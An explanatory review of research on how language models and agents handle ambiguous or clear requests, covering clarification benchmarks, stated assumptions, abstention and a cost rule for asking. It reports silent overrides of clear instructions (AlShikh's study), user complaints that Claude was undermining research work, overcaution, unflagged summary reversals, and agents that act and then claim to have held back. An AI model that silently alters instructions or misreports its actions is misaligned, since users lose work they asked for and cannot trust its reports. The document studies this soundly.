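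Other knowledge, including common ground, can reverse the conclusion. If the listener already thinks the speaker is more than 1.5 times as likely to want the circle as the square, the circle is still the better guess after "blue".

By the same reasoning, the weight of each reading in the sum over readings depends on how common the intention is and how likely someone with that intention is to choose those words. "Remove duplicates" is about as short as "clean up", so if most people who want only the duplicates removed say so, fewer of the people who write "clean up" mean that. But this inference depends on the writer having considered the alternatives, and an office worker in a hurry may have typed the first phrase that came to mind.

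### Whether people really reason this way

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A separate group bet on which object a speaker would be likely to mention, which measured how much each one stood out. The correlation between the model's predictions and the listeners' bets was 0.99, and it was still 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed predictions of 0% and 100%.

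The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Sikos and colleagues calculated that considering what else the speaker could have said could identify the object in only about 17% of the trials. In most of the rest, the word either identified the object by itself or left an ambiguity that no reasoning could remove.

They also discuss a later replication that used only the informative kind of trial. In their example, people saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. The model predicts that people will favour the green circle after either "green" or "circle", because a speaker could have said "square" for the green square or "blue" for the blue circle. After "green", 64% of people chose the green circle. After "circle", only 35% did, while 65% chose the blue circle, the object that stood out most. If people had gone by prominence alone, about 29% would have chosen the green circle after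 "green" and 17% after "circle". People therefore seem to have reasoned about the speaker, but after "circle" this was not enough to outweigh the prominence of the blue circle.

In the first of their own experiments, Sikos and colleagues randomly assigned 3,374 people to choose words, interpret them or judge prominence. Speakers usually chose the more informative word, using it 97% of the time when it was a shape word and 89% of the time when it was a colour word. But listeners rarely took advantage of this. A simpler model based only on literal meaning and prominence predicted their choices better than the rational speech act model did.

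Participants each made one choice in a web game with a stranger, taking 16 seconds on average. Colleagues who talk every day have more reason to think about each other's choice of words, and more practice doing so. Still, the experiments show that people often don't draw inferences from word choice even when they could.

### What a colleague has that a model may lack

A colleague in the same office usually has several advantages over a model that sees only the request:

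- They share a history with the worker, including the meeting about double counting.
- They can see the surroundings, such as which copy of the table is open on the worker's screen.
- They know the stakes, for instance that the report will go to the board and that restoring a deleted row takes a day.
- They are accountable later, because they will still be in the office on Friday if the figures are wrong.

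The office can give a model much of the information in this list by connecting the model to earlier messages and files or by adding a note about the report. It is harder to supply accountability, which gives the colleague a reason to check before acting. The colleague will also still be there on Friday, so the worker can correct them. A model may have no further contact with the worker after it delivers the table.

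When a model misreads a request, it may have lacked the necessary information or failed to use information it had. Adding a note to the request, as in the test described earlier, helps to show which happened. A model that then gets the task right had lacked information, while one that still gets it wrong has failed to use the note. More files and longer memory help with a lack of information, but they may do little for a model that ignores what it already has. Sometimes a model could have obtained the missing information by asking, as in the shopping experiment by Dai and colleagues.

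### Models and people with the same information

Some experiments give people and models identical text, so the people have none of a colleague's extra knowledge and the comparison covers only how each uses the text. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked both to label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with an X or a Y. The label could depend on either of two features, in this case whether the sentence mentioned an animal or whether it mentioned an outdoor place. Participants saw two labelled examples that fitted both rules, and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or left it out.

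When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Smaller models trained on human feedback did poorly, as did large models trained without it.

In a second experiment, participants got no helpful instruction and had to work out the rule from up to 20 examples, learning the right answer after each guess. text-davinci-002 beat the human participants, but Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this superhuman, because the people may have become tired or distracted over 20 examples. All the models also fell well short of an ideal learner that identifies the rule as soon as the examples allow it.

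These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It shows that by 2022 a model could use context about as well as people on a simple task when the text contained everything it needed. Training an older model on 272 ambiguous examples closed its gap with text-davinci-002 on tasks it had not seen, while training it on unambiguous versions did not help.

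People did better than the models when the rule depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, scoring 100% even when the instruction did not name that feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out more to people than it did to the models. A reader who notices the same things as the writer can sometimes do without the instruction.

### Learning whom to trust

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn when an inference from context is safe. In the paper's building game, a speaker might say "stack three blue blocks" and then "stack two blocks", and the listener would naturally infer that the new blocks should also be blue. This kind of inference is always right when the speaker is Pragmatic Pia but often wrong when the speaker is Literal Lisa, although everything Lisa says explicitly is reliable.

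Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. After every attempt, the builder saw the structure the speaker had wanted. In one version, the builder also rated its confidence from 1 to 4. On the incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.28 lower and Claude Opus 4.5's were 0.1 lower. People distinguished between the speakers more sharply than any of the models did.

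The other version, called Build What I Mean, let models ask a question instead of guessing. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A builder who guesses the natural way gets all of Pia's 12 incomplete instructions right but only four of Lisa's 12. Guessing therefore earns 10 points per instruction with Pia and loses an average of 3.3 with Lisa, while asking earns a net 5 with either. A builder who knew this would ask about all of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's, for a total of 180 points on the 24 instructions. Always asking would earn 120, and never asking would earn 80.

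| Model | Average questions to Pia | Average questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models came near the best policy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked for clarification, although its confidence ratings had distinguished between the speakers most clearly. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. The models had the feedback they needed but didn't use it. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the speakers, the models said that Pia was easier to follow and that Lisa left out more information, although both left out the same amount.

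The comparison with people is less clear. The human participants did a version of the task in which questions carried no penalty and received no reply. Half never asked a question, and the other half asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, a difference of about two questions per 20 instructions. Claude's difference was one question per 20. People adapted somewhat more than Claude did, but nobody knows how they would have behaved under the models' scoring.

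### How often each side checks

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the function of each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

| What happened | Share of turns with a chatbot | Share of turns with a human assistant |
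|---|---|---|
| The assistant clarified something | 2% | 2% |
| The user clarified something | 6% | 3% |
| The assistant answered more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| The user corrected a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. That figure compares chatbots with their users, and the human assistants clarified just as rarely as the chatbots. The chatbots and human assistants differed more in how often they said too much and how often users had to correct them. Even these comparisons are rough, because the collections contain different kinds of task.

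Early misunderstandings also tended to lead to more. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns dealt with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next turn would too was 30%.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from WildChat requests, using a program that predicts the user's next move to decide which requests need a question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always answered directly when the test called for a direct answer, but asked a suitable question only about 2% of the time when it called for one. The program's predictions were only somewhat better than chance, so some of the apparent failures may have been reasonable answers.

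The earlier study by Shaikh and colleagues (2023) offers a fairer comparison because GPT-3.5 responded to the same conversations that people had been in. The researchers had the model write the expert's next message at each point in lessons, emotional-support chats and attempts at persuasion. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the experts' to ask a clarifying or follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. For example, language teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%.

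In the emotional-support chats, instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions raised the share of its messages containing them from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. The model still agreed poorly with the supporters about when to ask, so training models to ask at the right moments is a separate problem from making them ask more often.

### How people misread each other

Clarification was rare even among people, at 2% to 4% of messages in most of these collections, although misunderstandings are not rare. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues found that speakers tend to overestimate how often listeners have understood them. Because speakers know what they mean, they can easily miss that their words allow another reading.

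Each person in a conversation acts on their own belief about what common ground they share, and that belief can be wrong without either of them noticing. Clark imagines looking at a shell on a beach with his son. He takes it for a snail shell and his son takes it for a conch, but each believes that they agree.

A colleague could make the same mistake with the customer table. They might remember the meeting about duplicates, confidently remove 40 rows, and learn on Friday that the worker meant a later conversation about missing phone numbers. Shared history makes a colleague more likely to choose the right reading, but it can also make them sure of a wrong one. A model without that history would not make this particular mistake, and it might do better by asking what the worker meant.

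In Clark's example, the father and son discover their error when the father later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?" People who keep talking have many such chances to discover a misunderstanding. An office worker who copies a model's table into the report and closes the chat loses most of these chances.

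## Noticing an ambiguity and telling the user

Even if a model will have no further contact with the office worker, it can use its one reply to show that there was a choice to make. Handling an ambiguous request well can involve four things:

1. Detecting the ambiguity, which means recognising that "clean up" allows more than one reading.
2. Identifying the rival readings, which here are removing duplicates, deleting incomplete rows and standardising formats.
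3. Stating the assumption, for example by returning 960 rows with the note "I removed duplicates and kept the incomplete rows."
4. Stopping to ask, which means leaving the table alone until the worker has chosen.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might call a request vague without being able to say what else the request could mean, or mention an assumption out of habit without having considered any alternative. A worker who receives 960 rows and no note can't tell whether the model overlooked the other readings or noticed them and guessed. Researchers can learn more by testing each ability separately.

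### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. According to the dataset's annotators, 575 of these questions have several answers and 425 have only one. In one test, the models simply answered the questions. In the other, they had to label each question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain the label and list any possible interpretations.

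Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the same questions, seven of the ten requested clarification less than 1% of the time. The Claude models asked more often than most, but Claude Haiku, which asked the most, requested clarification on only 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. It also did so on 5.4% of the clear ones, so it was no more likely to ask when a question was ambiguous.

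Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to each question. On ambiguous questions, the average share of correct answers rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages contained nothing about the person asking, so they could not show which reading that person meant.

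All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The text lists the two Claude models as version 3.5, but one appendix table gives version 4.5.

### Whether the models knew

The title of the study implies that the models knew which questions were ambiguous. Recognising 60–80% of them is not enough to show this, because a model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100%. The test is whether a model applies the label more often to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. These are the results for five of the models, without the Wikipedia passages:

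| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 |

Qwen2.5-14B called about two-thirds of all questions ambiguous, whether or not they were, so its 69.7% score is almost no evidence that it could recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o recognised the most ambiguous questions, but it also wrongly flagged many unambiguous ones, including 65% of those rewritten to specify a single reading. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were best at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, but still made many mistakes.

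The false alarms may be less serious than they look. AmbigQA's annotators probably missed some answers, so some questions labeled clear may have several. The prompt also defined ambiguity broadly enough to include any question that could refer to different "contexts", as most short questions can.

When given the Wikipedia passages, six of the ten models recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treated the passages mainly as a sign that the question was answerable. But most models also flagged fewer clear questions as ambiguous, and for nine of the ten, the gap between the rates of correct and false flags grew. Claude Haiku's gap grew from 7 to 25 percentage points. The passages therefore seem to have helped models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, even though the same models asked for clarification less often.

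The stronger models had some information about ambiguity that they did not use when answering, while several others had very little. Training that favours complete answers may explain why the stronger models left it out of their answers, but the experiment did not test this.

### Finding the right alternatives

A model that correctly calls a question ambiguous may still be wrong about why. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type of ambiguity and compared the results with explanations from people. The models too often attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things, and often missed questions that left their scope open. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a list of continents, fronts or individual battles. A model that misidentifies the ambiguity is likely to ask a clarifying question that doesn't help.

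Instead of asking the user which reading they meant, a model can answer every reading, but then it has to know all the answers. The ambiguous questions in the sample had about four readings each, and GPT-4.1 answered every specific version correctly for only 21% of the questions, so a complete list of its answers would usually have contained at least one mistake.

The study also had no separate category for answers that state their assumption. A model that replied "Assuming you mean the London premiere, 4 November 2001" would count as answering directly, just like one that gave only the date. The results therefore show that these models rarely asked for clarification, but not how often they made an assumption without stating it.

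### Stating the assumption

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied stated assumptions directly, using newer models. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a simulated user who could answer questions and request changes. Another language model, without being told which model had produced each record, then labelled 23 aspects of the agent's behaviour, including how it dealt with missing information. On a sample that three people had also labelled, its labels matched the majority label about 84% of the time.

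Most of the GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, although some of the smaller ones did not. Models from Qwen and Google often filled in missing information without asking the user or mentioning their assumptions. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport, books accommodation based on a model's plan, and then discovers that the plan assumes access to a car.

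The models differed in a similar way when a user's requirements conflicted. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

The Google models tested were Gemini 3.7 Flash and three open Gemma models, so the results do not cover Google's largest models. A model's developer is also not a reliable guide to how it behaves. The GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly, but Claude Opus and Claude Haiku differed considerably.

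Some models avoided choosing a single reading. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. Covering every reading works well when each answer is short and the user can easily pick the right one. It works less well for an agent that has to edit the office worker's only copy of a table.

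Asking a model whether it usually states its assumptions is an unreliable way to find out, because the models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects. The behaviour can also be hard to change. Instructions shifted some habits readily but barely affected others, and when Song and colleagues trained one model on another's records, the trained model kept much of its original behaviour.

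### Telling the user and carrying on

A note about an assumption is useful only if the user reads it in time to act on it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested two coding agents on 40 small projects, each with an instruction file that specified one convention and existing code that followed another. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the out-of-date file anyway.

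The other agent, Codex CLI, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. Following the file was defensible, because the file was an instruction and the code was only something the agent found while working. Wu attributes the behaviour to this difference, since developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

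These projects contained a conflict between two sources rather than an ambiguous phrase, but Claude Code's results show that an agent can notice and report a problem without stopping. A report may be all a developer needs for a small code change, but an office worker whose agent has already deleted 120 customer records would probably have preferred to be asked first.

### Holding back from the task

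In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. They built an automated pipeline that generated 263 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent everything it needed. The second was the same except for a single change that made going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or an action that could mean several things. An agent passed only if it did the first task and either refused the second or asked for clarification. It failed if it stated an assumption and went ahead with the second task, or stopped without saying why.

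An agent that always asks or always acts can't score well under this design, because it fails one half of every pair. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59% of those they should hold back from.

Ambiguous actions gave them more trouble than missing details did:

| Model | Pairs passed when a detail was missing | Pairs passed when the action was ambiguous |
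|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Average of all 17 models | 51% | 39% |

GLM-5 was the only model of the 17 that did better with ambiguous actions. A likely reason for the general pattern is that a missing detail leaves a blank in the command. For example, an agent that has to send an invoice needs an address. But if the request is to "clean up" a table, the agent can always find something to do, and nothing forces it to notice that it could have done something else.

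Liu and colleagues found that agents were no more careful when a task would change something, such as by deleting a file or sending money, than when they only had to write a report. Among the pairs where an agent could do the ordinary task, it correctly held back 57% of the time if the task would change something and 59% of the time if it would not.

They also sorted what happened on the tasks that agents should not have carried out. These figures cover all eight kinds of problem in the test, including faulty tools and conflicting evidence as well as ambiguity:

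- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead and gave the user a result as if nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, it did not go ahead, but it neither refused clearly nor asked for clarification.
- In 2.6%, it went ahead and then told the user that it had held back.

The last kind is rare but especially misleading, because an agent can recognise a problem and describe it well, but too late to help. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

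Some tasks revealed their problem only while the agent was working, for example when it opened a file. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had returned the relevant information before the agent went ahead. Giving an agent the information is therefore not enough to make it stop. The models may not have recognised its importance, so the failures do not prove that they knowingly ignored the problem.

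Claude and Gemini models released since these tests held back correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at doing tasks but worse at holding back.

### Three ways to fail at clarifying

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, gave eleven coding agents programming problems that they had made vague on purpose. The agents' instructions told them to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. From the failures, Li and colleagues identified three patterns:

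- The agent acts on a likely reading and doesn't mention it. One of their examples is an agent that takes "clean up" to mean a command that deletes rows with missing values, which is how the office worker would end up with 880 customers.
- The agent asks a question that is too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?" It has detected a problem but has not identified the rival readings.
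- The agent invents a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted," and continues.

In the third pattern, the agent states its assumption. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted the agent to ask, whereas Song and colleagues treat it as more open than leaving the assumption unsaid. Both views are reasonable, since a stated assumption lets the user correct the result, while a question prevents the wrong result but makes the user wait.

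What counts as an ambiguity can affect which responses count as failures. In one case, the original problem asked for code to sort a list by each item's "id", and the vague version replaced "sort" with "organize". GPT-5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which the paper classes as a failure. But the original problem did not specify an order either, and most people who ask for a list sorted by "id" would expect ascending order, so CodeLlama probably guessed correctly, though it did not show that it had noticed a choice.

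Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are harder for agents than missing goals or missing conditions. AGENTABSTAIN's results suggest the same, but ClarEval's scores are weak support and less informative than the examples. GPT-5-Coder's overall score for asking about the user's goal, 0.87, is higher than its score on any of the three kinds of problem, so it cannot be their average.

Telling models to ask for clarification does not reliably work outside such tests. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were ambiguous, incomplete, contradictory or nonsensical. Depending on the model, between 58.0% and 98.8% of replies contained a substantive answer when the prompt called for clarification, refusal or delay. Telling the models to seek clarification reduced this rate only for GPT-4.1-mini.

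At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 also appeared to refuse ambiguous prompts in long runs. The pattern disappeared when Gupta gave each prompt its own conversation, so it had come from sending the prompts one after another in one conversation. Whether a model answers can depend on what came earlier in the conversation as well as on the request.

### Silent changes to clear instructions

A model can also depart from what a user wants when the instruction is clear. Suppose the office worker writes "Remove exact duplicates and change nothing else," and the model also deletes the customers without phone numbers. This is a silent override, because the model replaced part of the instruction. It differs from a silent assumption, which fills a gap that the user left.

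In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) measured silent overrides in 15 models. A silent override occurs when a model weakens or alters the user's instructions without flagging the change. The 145 test prompts were lawful, clear work orders from 12 areas of business, such as writing a staff policy or drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. By AlShikh's standard, a model should either write what the user requested or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft.

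| Model | Orders silently overridden |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models, combined | 5.8% |

Excluding runs without complete results raises the rates for the two Claude models to 46.3% and 35.8%. Legal work had the highest rates, at 70.8% for the two Claude models together and 19.9% for the other models. The gap was wider in human resources, where the rates were 66.7% and 5.1%.

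These results contrast with those of Song and colleagues, who found that most Claude models tell users about their assumptions. The two studies used different Claude models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. A model may readily mention the gaps it has filled but not mention that it has softened a contract term.

AlShikh has a commercial interest in the comparison as a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Writer, which has its own family of language models. According to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, these are the Palmyra models, and Writer's customers are large companies. This interest makes a replication by someone without a competing product more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

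The definition also requires difficult judgements. Suppose a user asks for a contract with payment due in 60 days, without mentioning late fees. A model that changes 60 days to 30 overrides the instruction, but one that adds a standard late-fee clause could be filling a gap, as a human lawyer might. If a grader counts both as overrides, models that add a lot of protective wording will score badly. The large gap between models suggests a real difference in behaviour, but the exact rates depend on how the grader classifies such additions.

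AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. Claude admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of these conversations, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions are poor evidence of why the edits happened. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model writes its explanation after the event, and it is likely to apologise when accused, whether or not the apology is accurate.

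Users had made related complaints a few days earlier. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that some believed Claude was undermining their work, especially in machine-learning research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, attributed the problem to excessive caution. A spokesperson said that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. Those limits would not explain why a model altered a staff policy.

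In an earlier case, Anthropic planned not to tell users when safeguards limited Fable 5's effectiveness at some machine-learning work, according to company documentation that Breunig quotes. The company withdrew this policy after criticism from researchers. A user who received a weaker answer under the policy could not have prevented it by writing a clearer request.

Models can also silently change a document's meaning when they summarize it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) includes examples in which GPT-4o had to report only what a document stated, but reversed the document's claim without saying so. This happened even with added instructions meant to prevent it. The examples don't show how often such reversals occur.

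A careful user can detect an override by comparing the result with the request, because the two disagree. The same comparison would not reveal a silent assumption, since an 880-row table is consistent with "clean up". Clarifying questions can settle what "clean up" means, but they don't help a worker who has already said exactly what to do.

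## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Even when a question would settle what the office worker means, the worker has to stop to read and answer it, and the model can't continue until they reply. Whether the question is worth this interruption depends on how likely the model's best guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that the best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. All costs are in the same unit, such as minutes of the worker's time. If the model answers at once, its expected loss (the average over many such requests) is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks and the reply settles the matter, the only loss is *c*. So the model should ask when

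(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

For the customer-table request, the best guess has a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong table wastes 20 minutes of the worker's time, guessing wastes 10 minutes on average, so a question that takes 3 minutes is worth asking. If a wrong table wastes only 4 minutes, the average is 2, and the model should go ahead without asking. According to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz described clarification as this kind of decision in 2000.

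A reply does not always settle the matter. The worker may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question, and the model may misuse what it hears. Let *q* be the chance that the model gets the task right after the reply. It should then ask when

(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If *q* is 1, this is the same as the first rule. A question such as "Can you provide more details?" may leave *q* no higher than *p*, and then it isn't worth asking, however large the loss. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent condition, in which asking is worthwhile if the expected gain in accuracy is greater than the penalty for asking.

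### Counting the errors that nobody notices

The loss from a wrong guess depends heavily on whether the worker notices it. Let *d* be the chance of noticing, *R* the cost of repairing an error that the worker notices, and *U* the cost of one that goes unnoticed. Then

*L* = *d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *U*

Suppose the worker can fix a wrong table in 10 minutes if they spot it before Friday. If they don't, the wrong customer count goes to the board, and correcting the report and everything based on it takes 300 minutes. A question takes 3 minutes, and the model's best guess is right 95% of the time.

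| Chance of noticing, *d* | Loss from a wrong guess, *L* | Expected loss from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 minutes | 1.95 minutes | Answer |
| 0.3 | 213 minutes | 10.65 minutes | Ask |

The model's guesses are equally accurate in both rows. With these figures, asking becomes the better choice once the chance that the user notices a wrong guess falls below about 83%. If the user is unlikely to notice a wrong guess, even a model that guesses right 19 times out of 20 may still need to ask.

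Stating an assumption can be better than either option, because it raises *d*. If the note "I removed duplicates and kept the incomplete rows" raised the worker's chance of noticing from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected loss would fall from 10.65 minutes to 1.95, which is less than the time a question would take. This only works if repair is quick. If an agent has changed the only copy of the table and restoring it takes 300 minutes, *R* equals *U*, and the expected loss is 15 minutes however likely the worker is to notice.

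A model can also answer several readings at once. Berant and colleagues trained a model to choose between guessing, listing several answers and asking, given a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. A user who is driving may prefer a short clarifying question, while someone at a desk may prefer to read both answers. Models that were only told the penalties did not adjust their behaviour properly, but the trained model did, even for penalties not used in training.

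A model has only rough estimates of these quantities. It may not know how closely the worker will check the table, and giving the same answer twice doesn't show that its guess has a high *p*. But rough estimates are often good enough, because the possible loss varies far more from one request to another than the burden of answering a question does.

### Evidence that asking helps

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much a coding agent gains from asking questions. They took 500 GitHub issues (reports of problems in shared software) and had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each. Agents tried to fix the problem in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report. In the third setting, the instructions required the agent to ask questions.

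Asking clarifying questions improved results by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. With questions allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These gains may be larger than developers would see in practice, because the summaries left out more code and error messages than real users' vague reports do. The simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change, which a real user often wouldn't know.

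The number of questions mattered less than what the agent did before asking. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user didn't know, so the user's replies could not help.

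In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks, in which an agent might take dozens or hundreds of steps. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated user. The results below are for 100 tasks that require various online services and other tools. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

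| Model | Success without questions | Success with questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked | Questions in each such attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. No model in the table fully recovered the success rate it had with complete instructions, which ranged from 87% to 100% across models. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing but still succeeded on 79% of them. An agent can sometimes find the missing information for these tasks in the code.

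Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When the instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions. The model could evidently ask more selectively when the user seemed to have little time, although it succeeded less often as a result.

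More recent models still differ widely in how often they ask. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office and personal tasks that depended on something only the user knew, such as a preferred time for a family dinner. Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the simulated user in 47.7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 96.2%. Across all models, 29.5% of attempts ended without the model consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied.

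The gap between 4.7% and 50.5% is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose tasks that an agent could rarely complete without the user. Models that ask may also be better at the rest of the task. Some of the consultations were not real questions. The researchers read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 and found that 22 requested the missing information, while others did things like report that the task was complete after guessing that information.

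Searching for an answer can also take more work than asking the user. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in each run, searching the user's services for information that wasn't there. In a simpler harness, it asked the user for the information and got it.

### When asking does not help

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. They had a language model rewrite each of 74 tasks in the words of four characters, such as an older adult or an expert in the field. The same model then played the character and answered the agent's questions. Across nine agents, the average completion score fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the characters' requests.

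If missing information were the main cause of this loss, asking questions should have recovered much of it. In a rerun that required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the characters' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also took 9.5 more steps per task on average.

A clarifying question is of little use to an agent that already knows the requirement and fails to carry it out, and most of the losses were of this kind. In 59.9% of the cases where a character's request scored below the original, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got some of it wrong. Only 17.1% of cases lost points solely because the user had left something out.

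In the main experiment, the nine agents asked 609 questions without being forced to, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Agents did not always meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. On tasks that involved finding information, they did so in only 10 of 33 cases.

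Forced questions hurt performance most when the instructions were already complete. On tasks that required an action on a website, such as making a booking, GPT-6 Astra's score with the original instructions fell from 0.583 to 0.472 when it was forced to ask. Five tasks that had succeeded now failed because the simulated user added a condition that was not in the instructions, such as a year for which the site had no data. In terms of the rule, these replies made *q* lower than *p*.

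The study also gives a rough idea of how often users notice errors. When the agent replied with its result, the simulated users judged 56% of failed action tasks to be done. That fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website.

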